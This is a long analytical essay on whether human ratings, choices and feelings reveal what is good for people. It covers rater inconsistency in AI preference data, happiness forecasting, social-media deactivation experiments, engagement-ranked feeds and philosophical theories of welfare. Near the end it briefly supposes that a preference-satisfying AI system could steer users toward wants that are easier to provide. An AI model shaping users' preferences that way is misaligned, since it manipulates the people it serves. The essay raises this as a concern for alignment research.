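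But Li and colleagues deliberately generated prompts on the same theme that ranged from benign to unambiguously harmful. One rater might give 10 to a parent's question about online grooming and 95 to a request for help with grooming, while another gives 90 to both. The second rater's scores vary less within the theme, so the filter would tend to treat her as more consistent, although the first rater paid more attention to what each person was asking. This could also explain why the "consistent" raters were harsher.

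The 18.6% figure is hard to reconstruct. In the simulation in the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and checked whether most of them scored it above 50. The majority label changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, which is close to the published figure, but the researchers do not say that they added them. If they did, the 18.6% is not the effect of removing inconsistent raters.

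Labels for borderline prompts also flip easily. Li and colleagues chose 64% of their prompts from the three middle levels of an eleven-level harm scale to study disagreement. Dropping half of the raters at random might flip some of these labels too, but the simulation did not include that comparison. The experiment shows that it matters whom a developer asks about borderline cases, but it does not show that the removed raters lacked genuine preferences.

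### Could better statistics or more raters solve the problem?

Ghafouri and colleagues consider several replies to their argument, including that richer statistical models could account for the inconsistency, for example by estimating how reliable each rater is. In the earlier example, a model given that 40% of the raters were guessing could recover the original 75% from the observed 65% ((0.65 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.75). The researchers answer that a person with no opinion needs different treatment from a person whose opinion depends on the wording, and that ordinary noise models work poorly when errors tend in one direction. But they did not test a richer model on their data, and their evidence that errors tend in one direction comes from the questionable filter, so this reply remains largely unanswered.

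Another reply is that people are not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues say that the inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, but they give no figures. Their comparison of equivalent prompts provides some evidence against random answering. Large differences were four to five times as common for the two technical pairs as for the Goldman Sachs questions, and the rates should have been more alike if raters were moving the slider at random. Careless reading remains a possible explanation, since it would affect answers to technical prompts more than answers to simple ones.

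Attention checks may also be a poor way to tell whether inattention explains the instability. According to PPC Land, Jenke and King found that pass rates ranged from about 30% to nearly 100%, depending on the check. Their results on time pressure and preoccupation suggest that inattention explains part of the instability, but about a quarter of answers still flipped when people had six seconds.

A more optimistic reply is that errors average out over many judgements. This is true of random errors, if there are enough raters. When 75% of raters favour A, a majority of five will favour A about 90% of the time. If 40% of raters guess at random and the rest split as before, this drops to 76%, but with 101 raters A would win almost every time in both cases. But if the guessers share a strong bias towards the first option and B always comes first, a larger sample makes B more certain to win.

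The equivalent prompts give some reason to think that wording can bias raters in the same direction. One version of the reactor request averaged 80 and the other 65, so averaging over about 90 people did not remove the difference. Averaging seems to have worked for the other two pairs, whose averages were almost identical even though some individuals contradicted themselves. Nobody has yet shown with these data that filtering or reweighting raters produces a better reward model, and Ghafouri and colleagues call this an open question.

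### Testing for consistency

Developers could build small tests into the rating work to check how consistent their raters are. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating some items later, rewording others without changing the meaning, reversing the order of the options, and checking whether a person's judgements on related items fit together. Repeating items is the simplest test. Repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings would add 500 ratings, which would cost $250 at 50 cents each.

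The researchers recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater. That is enough to identify someone who answers at random most of the time, but not to detect small differences in consistency between raters. A rater who repeats her answer 70% of the time in the long run could easily score from 50% to 90% on 20 repeats. Developers also can't avoid the problem by recruiting certain kinds of people, because age, education, politics and personality predicted almost none of the inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues measured.

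*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes using these repeated comparisons to monitor raters and tying their pay to how often their answers match. This would reward raters who follow a simple rule as well as those who judge carefully. A rater who always picks the longer reply would be perfectly consistent without reading either one. Reversing the order of the replies would catch a rater who always picks the first, but not a rater who always picks the longer.

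Even conscientious, consistent raters may understand the task differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. Both could give consistent answers when a question is repeated, reworded or reversed, and the developer would still be averaging answers to two different questions.

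## How often do feelings, choices and considered judgements agree?

A person can have a clear, stable preference and still expect to be happier with the option she turns down. To measure how often this happens, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, surveyed 2,699 people, who were patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, members of a national telephone sample or students at Cornell. Most of them read about pairs of options and said which one they thought they would choose and which would make them happier. One pair compared a job that paid $80,000 a year and left time for about seven and a half hours of sleep with a job that paid $140,000 but left time for only about six.

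People's choices matched their predictions of what would make them happier 83% of the time. On the job question, the two matched for 87% of the Denver patients. Another 12% expected to be happier with more sleep but would take the money, and only 1% did the reverse. If people had been answering carelessly, more of the mismatches should have gone the other way. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, such as friends or a shorter commute, people leaned more towards money when choosing than when predicting their happiness.

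The 83% depends heavily on which decisions the researchers asked about. When students chose between an apple and an orange, 5% of answers conflicted. When they chose between following their passion and a more practical career, 38% conflicted. Most of the students with conflicting answers about careers expected to be happier following their passion but would choose the practical career. Chance-corrected agreement (kappa) is about 0.72 for the Denver patients' answers about the two jobs, but 0.31 for the students' answers about careers.

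Some people whose answers matched would also have given conflicting answers if the amount of money had been different. Some of the Denver patients saw three versions of a choice between a higher income and a lasting legacy, each with a different income. Among those who answered consistently as the income rose, an average of 12% gave conflicting answers at each income, but 22% did so at least once.

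### What people want besides happiness

Benjamin and colleagues had the students compare the options on eleven other aspects of life, such as health, fun and social status, to find out what else they were aiming for. Predicted happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in the students' choices, the other eleven aspects alone explained 21%, and all twelve together explained 41%. The aspects that mattered most after happiness were a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the happiness of one's family, and social status. A one-point difference in predicted happiness went with nearly four times as large a difference in choice as a one-point difference in purpose, although this comparison assumes that students used the two scales the same way.

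Happiness therefore predicted what the students would choose better than any other single aspect did, but it predicted less well for the decisions that students elsewhere had listed as important in their own lives. In the career scenario, happiness alone explained 24% of the variation in choices, and adding the other aspects raised this to 37%.

When the researchers asked the students about any conflicts between their answers, only 7% said that these were errors, and 23% thought they would regret them. Many explained that they had weighed their own happiness against that of family and friends, or short-lived happiness against long-term success. A system that learned only from these students' choices would steer them into careers they expected to enjoy less, and many of them would approve of its doing so.

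The choices were hypothetical, and seeing both questions may have made people exaggerate the contrast. On average, the share of people favouring an option differed between the two questions by 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both, and by 7.4 points when different people answered each. The conflict seems real but is probably somewhat smaller than the main results suggest.

### Misjudging future feelings

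All these people were predicting their happiness, and they could have been wrong. The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson call such predictions affective forecasts. In a 1998 study they ran with several colleagues, assistant professors expected that getting or being refused tenure, a permanent academic post, would make a large difference to their happiness in the following years. Former assistant professors reported much the same happiness whether they had got tenure or not.

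Gilbert and Wilson's explanation is that people underestimate how well they will come to terms with a disappointment, and that they focus on the event and forget that friends, children and household problems will also occupy their thoughts. But the tenure study compared different people, and those who were refused tenure may have differed from the others in ways that affected their happiness.

A later experiment by Gilbert and Jane Ebert avoids this problem and links forecasts to choices. Students on a photography course printed two of their pictures and had to give one up. Some could change their minds over the next few days, while for others the decision was final. Those who could not change their minds ended up liking their picture more. Other students did not foresee this, and when they could choose between the two arrangements, most picked the one that let them swap, even though it tended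 to make them less satisfied.

The psychologist Linda Levine and her colleagues argued in 2012 that researchers had overstated how badly people predict their feelings. In many studies, people predicted how they would feel *about* an event but later reported how they felt in general. A football fan who predicts misery after a defeat may be right about how he will feel whenever he thinks of the match, even if he is generally cheerful the next day. Levine's group found that forecasts were much more accurate when people were clearly asked to predict and report the same thing. Gilbert and Wilson replied that the bias also appears in studies without this flaw. One such study is the photography experiment, in which students predicted and reported how much they liked a particular picture.

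### Wanting something without enjoying it

People can also feel a strong pull towards something that gives them little pleasure. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson call the pull "wanting" and the pleasure "liking", and argue that different brain systems produce them. In a 1989 experiment, they and a colleague destroyed most of the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without tube feeding. But when the researchers put sugar water in their mouths, the rats licked their lips as much as healthy rats did. In a later experiment, mice bred to have unusually high dopamine levels worked harder than ordinary mice for a sweet reward but showed no more signs of enjoying it.

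Berridge and Robinson used this distinction to explain addiction. They propose that repeated drug use makes the wanting system oversensitive, so a person can crave a drug more and more while enjoying it the same amount or less.

Researchers infer the rats' enjoyment from facial movements, and such inferences often fail in people. They are better supported in these experiments because researchers can control the taste and watch the reaction change. For example, if a sweet taste has made a rat ill, the rat gapes at it the next time, as it would at something bitter. Still, lip-licking does not establish what the rat consciously feels, which is partly why Berridge puts "liking" in quotation marks.

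Wanting and liking seem less cleanly separated in humans than in the animal experiments. In a 2019 experiment with music, a drug that raises dopamine levels increased both the pleasure people reported and the amount they would pay for songs, while a drug that blocks dopamine reduced both. It is well established that wanting and liking can diverge, but the animal experiments don't show how often this happens in ordinary phone use. Someone who checks an app forty times a day, or who has grown attached to a chatbot, clearly wants it in some sense, but the number of visits doesn't show whether they enjoy them.

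### Choosing what one would rather not choose

A lapse of self-control differs from a bad forecast because the person may know what will happen. In a 1998 experiment, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack for the following week. A week later, the researchers brought the snacks and let people choose again. Many who had asked for something healthy, such as an apple, now took a less healthy snack, such as a chocolate bar. The workers had learned nothing new about chocolate during the week, so new information probably doesn't explain the switch.

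Benjamin and colleagues looked for the same conflict by asking some people which option they would *want* themselves to choose. In 28% of cases, this differed from the option they expected to choose. Purpose, family and the other aims still helped to explain people's decisions when the researchers left out those cases, so self-control does not account for the role of these aims. For example, someone who takes a demanding job for her family's sake may wish she were happier in it but still stand by her choice.

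Self-control matters more for decisions that people make many times a day with little thought. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave people an app that let them limit their future screen time. People used the limits and cut their use substantially, though they could have put down their phones without the app. From this and other results, the economists estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That figure depends on their model of how habits form, but people's choice to restrict themselves is strong evidence that they were unhappy with some of their screen time.

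### What people charge to leave Facebook

Economists often measure the value of a free product by asking how much people would have to be paid to give it up. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) did this for Facebook before the 2018 American midterm elections. The median user asked for about $100 to deactivate their account for four weeks. Taken at face value, this means Facebook is worth a great deal to its users.

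From among the people willing to deactivate their accounts for about that much, the researchers then paid a randomly chosen group to do so. This group spent more time offline, including with friends and family and watching television alone. They knew less about the news and became less politically polarized. Their reported well-being was about 0.09 standard deviations higher. After the four weeks, they used Facebook less than the control group and asked for less money to give it up again.

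The price therefore suggested that Facebook was good for users, while their reported feelings suggested that it was bad for them. Part of the reason may be that people misjudged what life without Facebook would be like, since they lowered their price after trying it. But some of the $100 could reflect benefits that the well-being questions didn't measure. A user might pay to keep up with local news or a cousin's new baby even if doing so didn't improve her mood.

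A much larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election found a smaller effect. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who were willing to deactivate their accounts for $25 a week. About a quarter received $150 for staying away for six weeks, and the rest received $25 for one week. At the end, everyone reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

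On an index of the three answers, people who left Facebook for longer scored 0.060 standard deviations better, and those who left Instagram for longer scored 0.041 better. If feelings follow a bell curve, an improvement of 0.060 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The researchers compare this with an average improvement of 0.27 from psychological interventions. After they corrected for the number of outcomes tested, the Instagram result was not statistically significant at the threshold they had set in advance.

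The group that stayed away for longer also earned $125 more, so any improvement in their mood could have come from the money. Tracking data from participants' phones show that people who stayed off Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other apps, and people who stayed off Instagram spent all of it on other apps. The small effects are therefore mainly differences between using these platforms and using other apps, and they may be a poor guide to what would happen if people put their phones away.

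Both experiments also left out the people who asked for the most money. Those users may have had good reasons, such as belonging to a support group for a rare illness that meets only on Facebook, and leaving might have made them feel worse. The average effect does not show that any particular person who asks for $100 to leave Facebook has misjudged what it does for her.

### Paying for everyone to leave

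*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* gives another reason why a high price can be misleading. In it, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students stayed. With real money at stake, users asked for an average of $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. But they were willing to pay an average of $28 to have everyone, including themselves, leave TikTok, and $10 for Instagram.

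These answers are consistent. A student who quits Instagram on her own misses the party invitations and the jokes about last night, but if everyone quits, there is nothing on Instagram to miss. The price she asks to quit on her own accurately measures how much she wants the app while her friends are on it, but it includes compensation for being left out, a problem the app itself creates. Data on her daily visits alone would not reveal that she would prefer the platform not to exist.

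The question about everyone leaving is much less familiar than a question about one's own account, so some students may have worked out their answers on the spot. College students also have an unusually shared social life, and a retired man who uses Instagram to look at pictures of boats might not want others to leave. The dollar figures are probably less reliable than the reversal from charging to paying.

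### What Twitter's ranking showed people

Leaving a platform is a drastic test, and developers more often decide what to show people who stay. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied this decision on Twitter, now called X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Twitter's default feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, such as how likely the user was to reply, retweet or spend at least two minutes on a tweet. Platforms differ in what they count as engagement, and Facebook at one time gave extra weight to emoji reactions.

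In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them and covered the page so that they could not read the tweets early. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. On average, between two and three tweets appeared in both lists. Each person rated tweets from both lists, mixed together in random order, so the study compares two sets of tweets judged by the same reader, not people randomly assigned to different feeds. Many people took part more than once, which produced 1,730 sets of answers.

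For each tweet, people rated how angry, anxious, happy and sad the author seemed, and how much of each emotion the tweet made them feel, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely". They also said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it ("no", "indifferent" or "yes"). The table gives some of the differences, in standard deviations, between the ranked tweets and the most recent ones.

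| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger that readers saw in the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger that readers felt | +0.27 | +0.38 |
| Happiness that readers felt | +0.12 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more often hostile to the other political side (0.24 standard deviations each). After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). They also felt happier, angrier, more anxious and sadder. The researchers had expected the ranking to increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, because they assumed that people return to a platform that makes them feel good.

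Anger stands out in these results partly because the changes are measured in standard deviations. On the five-step scale, average anger rose by 0.11 of a step and average happiness by 0.09, but happiness varied more from person to person, so a similar change amounts to fewer standard deviations. For tweets in general, the ranking seems to have selected posts that provoked more of both emotions. Anger rose without any gain in happiness only for political tweets.

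Experiments inside Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so their behaviour favoured it. When asked, people barely favoured the ranked feed overall, and they preferred the chronological feed for political tweets. The disagreement is real but modest. With "no" counted as −1 and "yes" as +1, political tweets averaged 0.52 in the chronological feed and 0.47 in the ranked one. The ranked feed's selection was angrier, but people still said they were willing to see most of the tweets in it.

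### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues then used the same answers to build a third feed. For each person, they kept the ten tweets, out of the roughly twenty that person had rated, with the best answers to the question about wanting to see more, breaking ties at random. They had not planned this analysis in advance. Compared with the tweets Twitter's ranking chose, the tweets in this feed expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness, and readers' own emotions differed in the same way. The feed was also less partisan and less hostile.

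Some of this improvement was almost inevitable, because people rated how a tweet made them feel and whether they wanted more like it in the same survey. Someone who had just said that a tweet made her angry would probably be less inclined to ask for another, so choosing tweets people wanted more of would also favour tweets they had said made them feel better. A better test would rank new tweets by people's earlier answers and ask how they felt after a week of reading them.

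The calmer feed also had a political drawback. It was less partisan almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the other political side. It was less hostile because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but attacks on the other side remained about as common. The researchers found no significant difference between this feed and Twitter's ranking in how people felt about either side after reading.

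People who stopped to consider each tweet in the survey still wanted to hear from their own side. This fits poorly with an argument that defenders of stated preferences sometimes make, that engagement captures people's impulses and asking them brings out their better judgement. People may not have considered each tweet for long, though, since the survey covered about twenty in half an hour. Twitter's engagement ranking had also picked about half of the tweets, so there may have been few courteous ones from the other side to ask for.

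As one remedy, the researchers broke ties between tweets to which a user had given the same answer, favouring those without hostility to the other side. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share of tweets from the user's own side. By their own ratings, users were no worse off, since a tweet could only replace another they had rated equally. But the method could remove so much hostility because the question allowed only three answers, which left many tweets tied. A finer scale would produce fewer ties, and a developer who wanted to remove as much hostility would sometimes have to overrule what users said they wanted.

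## When feelings and preferences conflict, which shows what is good for a person?

A developer who overrides users' stated preferences to spare them hostile posts assumes that the gentler feed is better for them. More surveys of what users feel and want could not confirm this, because philosophers disagree about what such surveys would be evidence of. Hedonists would favour the feed that made users' lives more pleasant over time. Desire theorists would favour the one users wanted, and objective list theorists might ask which one left them better informed.

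### Is only the feeling good?

Hedonists start from the idea that nothing can be good for a person if it never affects how her life feels. In their view, money, friends and health are good for her because they make her experience more pleasant.

The best-known test of this view is a 1974 thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined a machine that gives people any experiences they like by stimulating their brains. Someone inside it believes she is writing a great novel or making a friend, but she is floating in a tank and has forgotten plugging in. If only the quality of experience mattered, everyone ought to plug in. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and concluded that they care about more than how their lives feel.

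People who refuse to plug into an experience machine, which would simulate a pleasant life, may do so only because they dislike giving up the life they know, a tendency called status quo bias. To test this, de Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, asked American undergraduates to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along and could now unplug. If people valued reality above all, nearly everyone should have wanted to leave, but many preferred to stay. He concluded that people are reluctant to abandon the life they have been experiencing, whether or not it is real. Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, also thinks status quo bias best explains the refusals. In a later essay, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), de Brigard adds that people may be avoiding risk.

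These replies weaken Nozick's evidence without showing that hedonism is true. A student who stays in the machine may be attached to the family and friends she knows there, and that attachment is also more than a wish for pleasant feelings. Even without bias, refusing the machine is a poor guide to welfare. A mother may refuse because her children need her, while agreeing that she would have a better time in the machine. Her refusal shows what she cares about, which may differ from what is good for her.

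Another version of the test avoids both problems because nobody has to choose. It compares two men whose lives feel exactly the same to them. One man's wife and friends love him, while the other's secretly despise him, and he never finds out. Hedonists have to say that the two men are equally well off, which many people find hard to believe. A hedonist can reply that deception usually comes out and causes misery, so we recoil from it even in a story where the man never finds out. That could explain the reaction, but it doesn't give us an independent reason to think the reaction is mistaken.

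### Is it good to get what one wants?

Desire theorists can easily explain what is wrong with the deceived man's life, since he wants his wife to love him and she doesn't. They can also explain why solitude is good for a hermit and bad for someone who loves parties. On their view, each person has a large say in what counts as a good life for her.

The most obvious problem with relying on preferences is that people sometimes want things because of false beliefs. Hersch's *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* gives the example of a thirsty woman who wants a drink because she doesn't know it contains arsenic. Getting what she wants kills her. Many desire theorists therefore count only informed preferences, the ones a person would have if she knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. This solves the arsenic problem but makes the theory much harder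 to apply, because nobody can observe what a user would want if she were fully informed.

Even a well-informed desire may not show what is good for a person if the desire is about someone else. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit gave the example of meeting a stranger who has what seems to be a fatal disease. You feel for him and want him to recover. Much later he does, but you never meet him again or learn of it. You got what you wanted, and you would have wanted it just as much with more information, but it is hard to believe that his recovery made your life go better.

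Desires about what happens after one's death raise a similar problem. Suppose a botanist spends her life protecting a rare orchid, and it flourishes fifty years after she dies. If this benefits her, it does so when she no longer exists. Some desire theorists accept this because they think a life's work can succeed or fail after the person has died. Others count only desires about a person's own life. That excludes the stranger's recovery, but it is hard to say which desires are about one's own life. A father's wish for his daughter to be happy is about her, but he would hardly call her happiness irrelevant to how his own life is going.

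In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009), the philosopher Daniel Hausman and his coauthor McPherson argue that welfare cannot be the satisfaction of preferences, because people act on false beliefs and often want things for others' sake. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare* (2012), Hausman extends this argument to preferences that are informed and rational. In one of Hersch's examples, a mildly hungry man gives his sandwich to a starving stranger, knowing that he will stay hungry himself. He has all the facts and gets what he wants, but he is worse off for giving up his lunch.

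A desire theorist could ask the man separately what he wants to do and what would be best for him, much as Benjamin and colleagues asked people about choice and happiness. He would easily distinguish the two questions. But his second answer is a judgement about what is good for him, so a theorist who relies on it is no longer explaining what is good for him in terms of what he wants.

*A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* defends the opposing view, that satisfying informed preferences constitutes welfare. Defenders of this view can point out that every rival theory implies that something can be good for people who would not want it if they were fully informed.

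### When people learn to want less

People can stop wanting things they cannot have, without noticing the change. Philosophers call the resulting preferences adaptive. The political theorist Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Hersch mentions three possible cases described by the economist Amartya Sen: a destitute beggar, a landless labourer and a subjugated housewife, all of whom may say that their lives are going well. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that governments should not treat such satisfaction as conclusive evidence that these people's lives are going well. She wants governments to secure certain opportunities, such as education and bodily safety, for everyone, including people who have learned not to ask for them.

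These cases also count against hedonism. If the housewife is cheerful and has what she wants, her feelings and preferences agree, so a system that checked only for conflicts between them would detect no problem.

Desire theorists can reply that she would want more if she knew how other women live. Sometimes there is evidence for this. If women who take paid work almost never want to go back, those who have never tried it may be missing something. But in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that preferences also change for reasons other than learning: they drift, people change them on purpose, and people adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. If the housewife moves to a city and comes to want a career, she may have discovered what she wanted all along, or the city may have shaped her wishes as her village once did.

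Objective list theorists answer more simply that the housewife lacks education and freedom, which are good for her whether or not she misses them. On this view, feelings and preferences are only indicators, useful because people tend to enjoy and want what is good for them. The strongest objection is that a man with loyal friends, good health and wide knowledge does not seem to be doing well if he takes no interest or pleasure in any of them. A list theorist can add enjoyment to the list, or say that friendship and knowledge benefit only people who value them. But a theorist who gives the second reply can no longer easily say that the housewife's lack of schooling is bad for her, because she does not value schooling.

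Dismissing people's contentment is especially risky in cases of disability. Dresser (2018), in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, notes that many people who become disabled adjust and enjoy a higher quality of life than non-disabled people expect. They too have come to terms with having fewer options, but it would be arrogant to tell a man who enjoys his life in a wheelchair that he is like the fox. One relevant difference is that he has lived both ways and the housewife has not, so his judgement is better informed than hers, or than that of a list theorist who has always been able to walk.

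### Preferences as evidence

Hausman thinks preferences can be good evidence of welfare even though welfare does not consist in satisfying them. According to Hersch, Hausman holds that people's choices are evidence of what is good for them when they have true beliefs about their options, are competent judges of what would benefit them, and are choosing with the aim of benefiting themselves.

The woman with the poisoned drink fails the first condition. Someone in passing despair who believes death would be best for him may fail the second. The man with the sandwich fails the third, and so does a smoker who knows smoking is bad for her but gives in to the craving.

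These conditions help to sort the earlier conflicts between choices and feelings. Many of the students who would have taken the practical career were thinking of their families, so their choice is weak evidence of what was best for them, though it was not a mistake. Paid raters who compare chatbot replies to someone else's medical question are not choosing anything for themselves, so on Hausman's account their comparisons are not direct evidence of anyone's welfare.

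To apply the conditions, an economist needs some idea of what benefits people. Hausman says platitudes are enough, for example, that enjoyment makes people better off and illness makes them worse off. Hersch reads him as using these easy cases to learn when people choose well, and then trusting their choices in similar cases that no platitude covers, such as whether school uniforms should be cotton or polyester.

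Hersch objects that Hausman's reasoning supports other measures too. It is also a platitude that people can usually tell how well their lives are going, so their reports of life satisfaction are evidence as well. Platitudes can discredit a measure. In one experiment, people who had just found a dime on a copying machine reported much greater happiness with their lives as a whole, though a dime does not improve a life that much. But if choices and life satisfaction favour different policies, and no platitude discredits either, Hausman's account gives no reason to trust one over the other. Hersch thinks policy-makers must then adopt a theory of welfare, decide on practical grounds, or give up trying to promote welfare.

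Hersch's objection is strong, but it applies to fewer cases than it seems to, because one measure is often more likely than the other to be wrong. Facebook users who had been paid to stay away asked for less money to do it again, which suggests that they had at first misjudged life without it. The case of the colonoscopy patients is harder. They remembered a longer procedure as less unpleasant, although it involved more discomfort. If welfare is the sum of pleasant and unpleasant moments, a patient who prefers the longer procedure is mistaken. If having a tolerable memory also matters, he may be right, and further ratings of his pain would not settle the question.

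Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that defenders of the evidential view still have to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence of welfare in ordinary cases, or at least the best evidence available. That is difficult without an independent measure of welfare to compare them with.

### A contented woman who once refused treatment

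In his 1993 book *Life's Dominion*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who was cheerful every day. He asked readers to suppose that years earlier, when her mind was intact, she had signed an advance directive refusing life-prolonging treatment if she developed dementia. If she then caught pneumonia that antibiotics would cure, her present feelings would favour treatment, but her past stated preference would rule it out.

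Dworkin's answer builds on his 1986 paper *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, where he asked why we let people make decisions that seem bad for them. One explanation, which he calls the evidentiary view, is that people usually know their own interests best. He thinks this cannot be the main reason, because we let people smoke who admit that smoking is bad for them, and we let a patient turn down treatment so that someone else can have it. His own explanation, which he calls the integrity view, is that people are entitled to shape their lives by their own values.

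Dworkin grants that Margo's directive carries little weight on the evidentiary view, because people are poor judges of what would be good for them in circumstances they have never been in. But it carries a lot of weight on the integrity view, because she was deciding what kind of life she would have led.

Dworkin argues that a person with serious dementia who now wants to live has not revoked her earlier decision, because she has lost the capacity to do so. He compares her to a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood transfusions. Dworkin thinks that if the man is of sound mind and begs for blood when he is about to die, his doctors should give it to him, because he has made a new decision. But if the accident that made the transfusion necessary has also deranged him, Dworkin thinks that giving him the blood he asks for would violate his autonomy, since he would be appalled when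 he recovered.

But Margo will never recover and be appalled. Dworkin replies that regret isn't what matters, because doctors should grant a competent man's plea even if they are sure he will regret it tomorrow. This shows that expected regret is not enough to justify refusing a competent person, but not that doctors may refuse an incompetent person who will have no regret.

Dworkin accepts that his argument has harsh consequences. It implies that respecting the patient's autonomy means refusing him even if he pleads to be kept alive. Dworkin allows, though, that people may be unable to refuse him or may have other good reasons not to.

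Dworkin also denies that treatment would be in Margo's interests. In *Life's Dominion* he distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a game of golf, from critical interests, which concern whether one's life as a whole is a good one. He thinks a person who doesn't enjoy golf misses nothing important, but her life is worse if her critical interests go unmet. Margo's happy afternoons serve her experiential interests, while her directive expressed her critical interests, which he thinks matter more.

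The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that doctors should sometimes disregard such directives when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. Her 2018 article gives two main reasons. The first is that people who sign directives often know little about life with dementia and tend to overestimate how bad an illness will be for them. The second is that by the time the directive applies, the patient may have forgotten the values behind it and have different concerns, which doctors and family have a duty to protect.

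The first reason depends on why the person signed the directive. In *Dilemmas in Implementing Advance Directives of Patients with Advanced Dementia* (2025), Cantor, Choi and Young present the invented case of Lee, a former newspaper editor whose directive refuses life-saving treatment once she can no longer read and understand a newspaper. Now she can't read or recognize her family, but she enjoys music on the radio. When she gets pneumonia and her doctors tell her a pill could save her, she says "I want to keep living." Her daughter asks the doctors to follow the directive.

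Norman Cantor, a law professor, sides with the daughter. Lee refused treatment because she thought such a life would be undignified and out of keeping with who she was, not because she expected to be miserable, so her present contentment does not show that she made a mistake. This is a good reply to Dresser in Lee's case, but it would not work for someone who had written "I would be wretched". A directive that gives reasons is therefore much more useful than one that only records a choice.

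Cantor also argues that Lee's plea should not decide the matter, because doctors would not let her die merely for saying "I would rather die" in the same condition. But the two cases are less alike than he suggests. Treating a contented patient despite such a remark protects her present welfare, as does treating Lee when she asks to live. Doctors can take either remark as evidence of how she is doing without letting it decide her treatment.

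William Choi, who argues the other side, says that Lee can still shape her life without remembering her past or reflecting on it. Many healthy people make important decisions by intuition, and nobody denies that their lives are their own. He adds that patients with dementia rate their quality of life higher than their caregivers rate it.

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska takes a position between Dworkin's and Dresser's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, she argues that a patient's current interests keep their authority as long as the patient can still value things. A woman with moderate Alzheimer's may still care about her family or believe in helping others, even if she is too confused to run her own life. Those caring for her should then help her act on these values, even if she once cared more about her independence.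 On this view, Margo's smile is not enough evidence, and her doctors would need to find out whether anything still matters to her, which is harder to observe than a good mood.

Margo's cheerfulness is much better evidence of what the next few months would be like for her than her directive is. But Dworkin treats the directive as a decision that others must respect, not as evidence of what those months would be like. He and Dresser disagree largely about whether it keeps that authority once Margo has lost the values behind it, so even a perfect measure of her feelings would not bring them closer to agreement.

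### Should AI systems aim to satisfy preferences?

Developers who train an AI system on people's choices need some assumption about how often people choose what they prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a common one, called Boltzmann rationality. For two options, it is the Bradley-Terry formula with the gap between the scores multiplied by β, a number for how reliably the person chooses the option she prefers. If someone picks A 73% of the time, her choices fit a β of 1 and a gap of 1 in favour of A, but they fit a β of −1 and a gap of 1 in favour of B equally well. The second explanation means that she prefers B and tends to pick the option she likes less, which is absurd as a general theory of people but close to how some smokers describe themselves. Developers cannot separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it by looking at choices alone, so they too need something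 like Hausman's conditions.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that developers should not align general-purpose AI systems with people's preferences, even if they could identify those preferences correctly. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and that a ranking leaves the reasons out. A reward model may learn that a woman preferred one reply without learning that she preferred it for its honesty, and then predict wrongly what she would want in a new situation. A single reward score also forces a ranking on options that are hard to rank at all. For example, a person deciding whether to stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedom, may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them.

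Their other main objection is that preferences change, and that the AI system may itself change them. A system built to satisfy a user's current preferences could steer her towards wanting things that are easier to provide. Using informed preferences would help when she changes her mind because she has learned something, but not when her values have changed.

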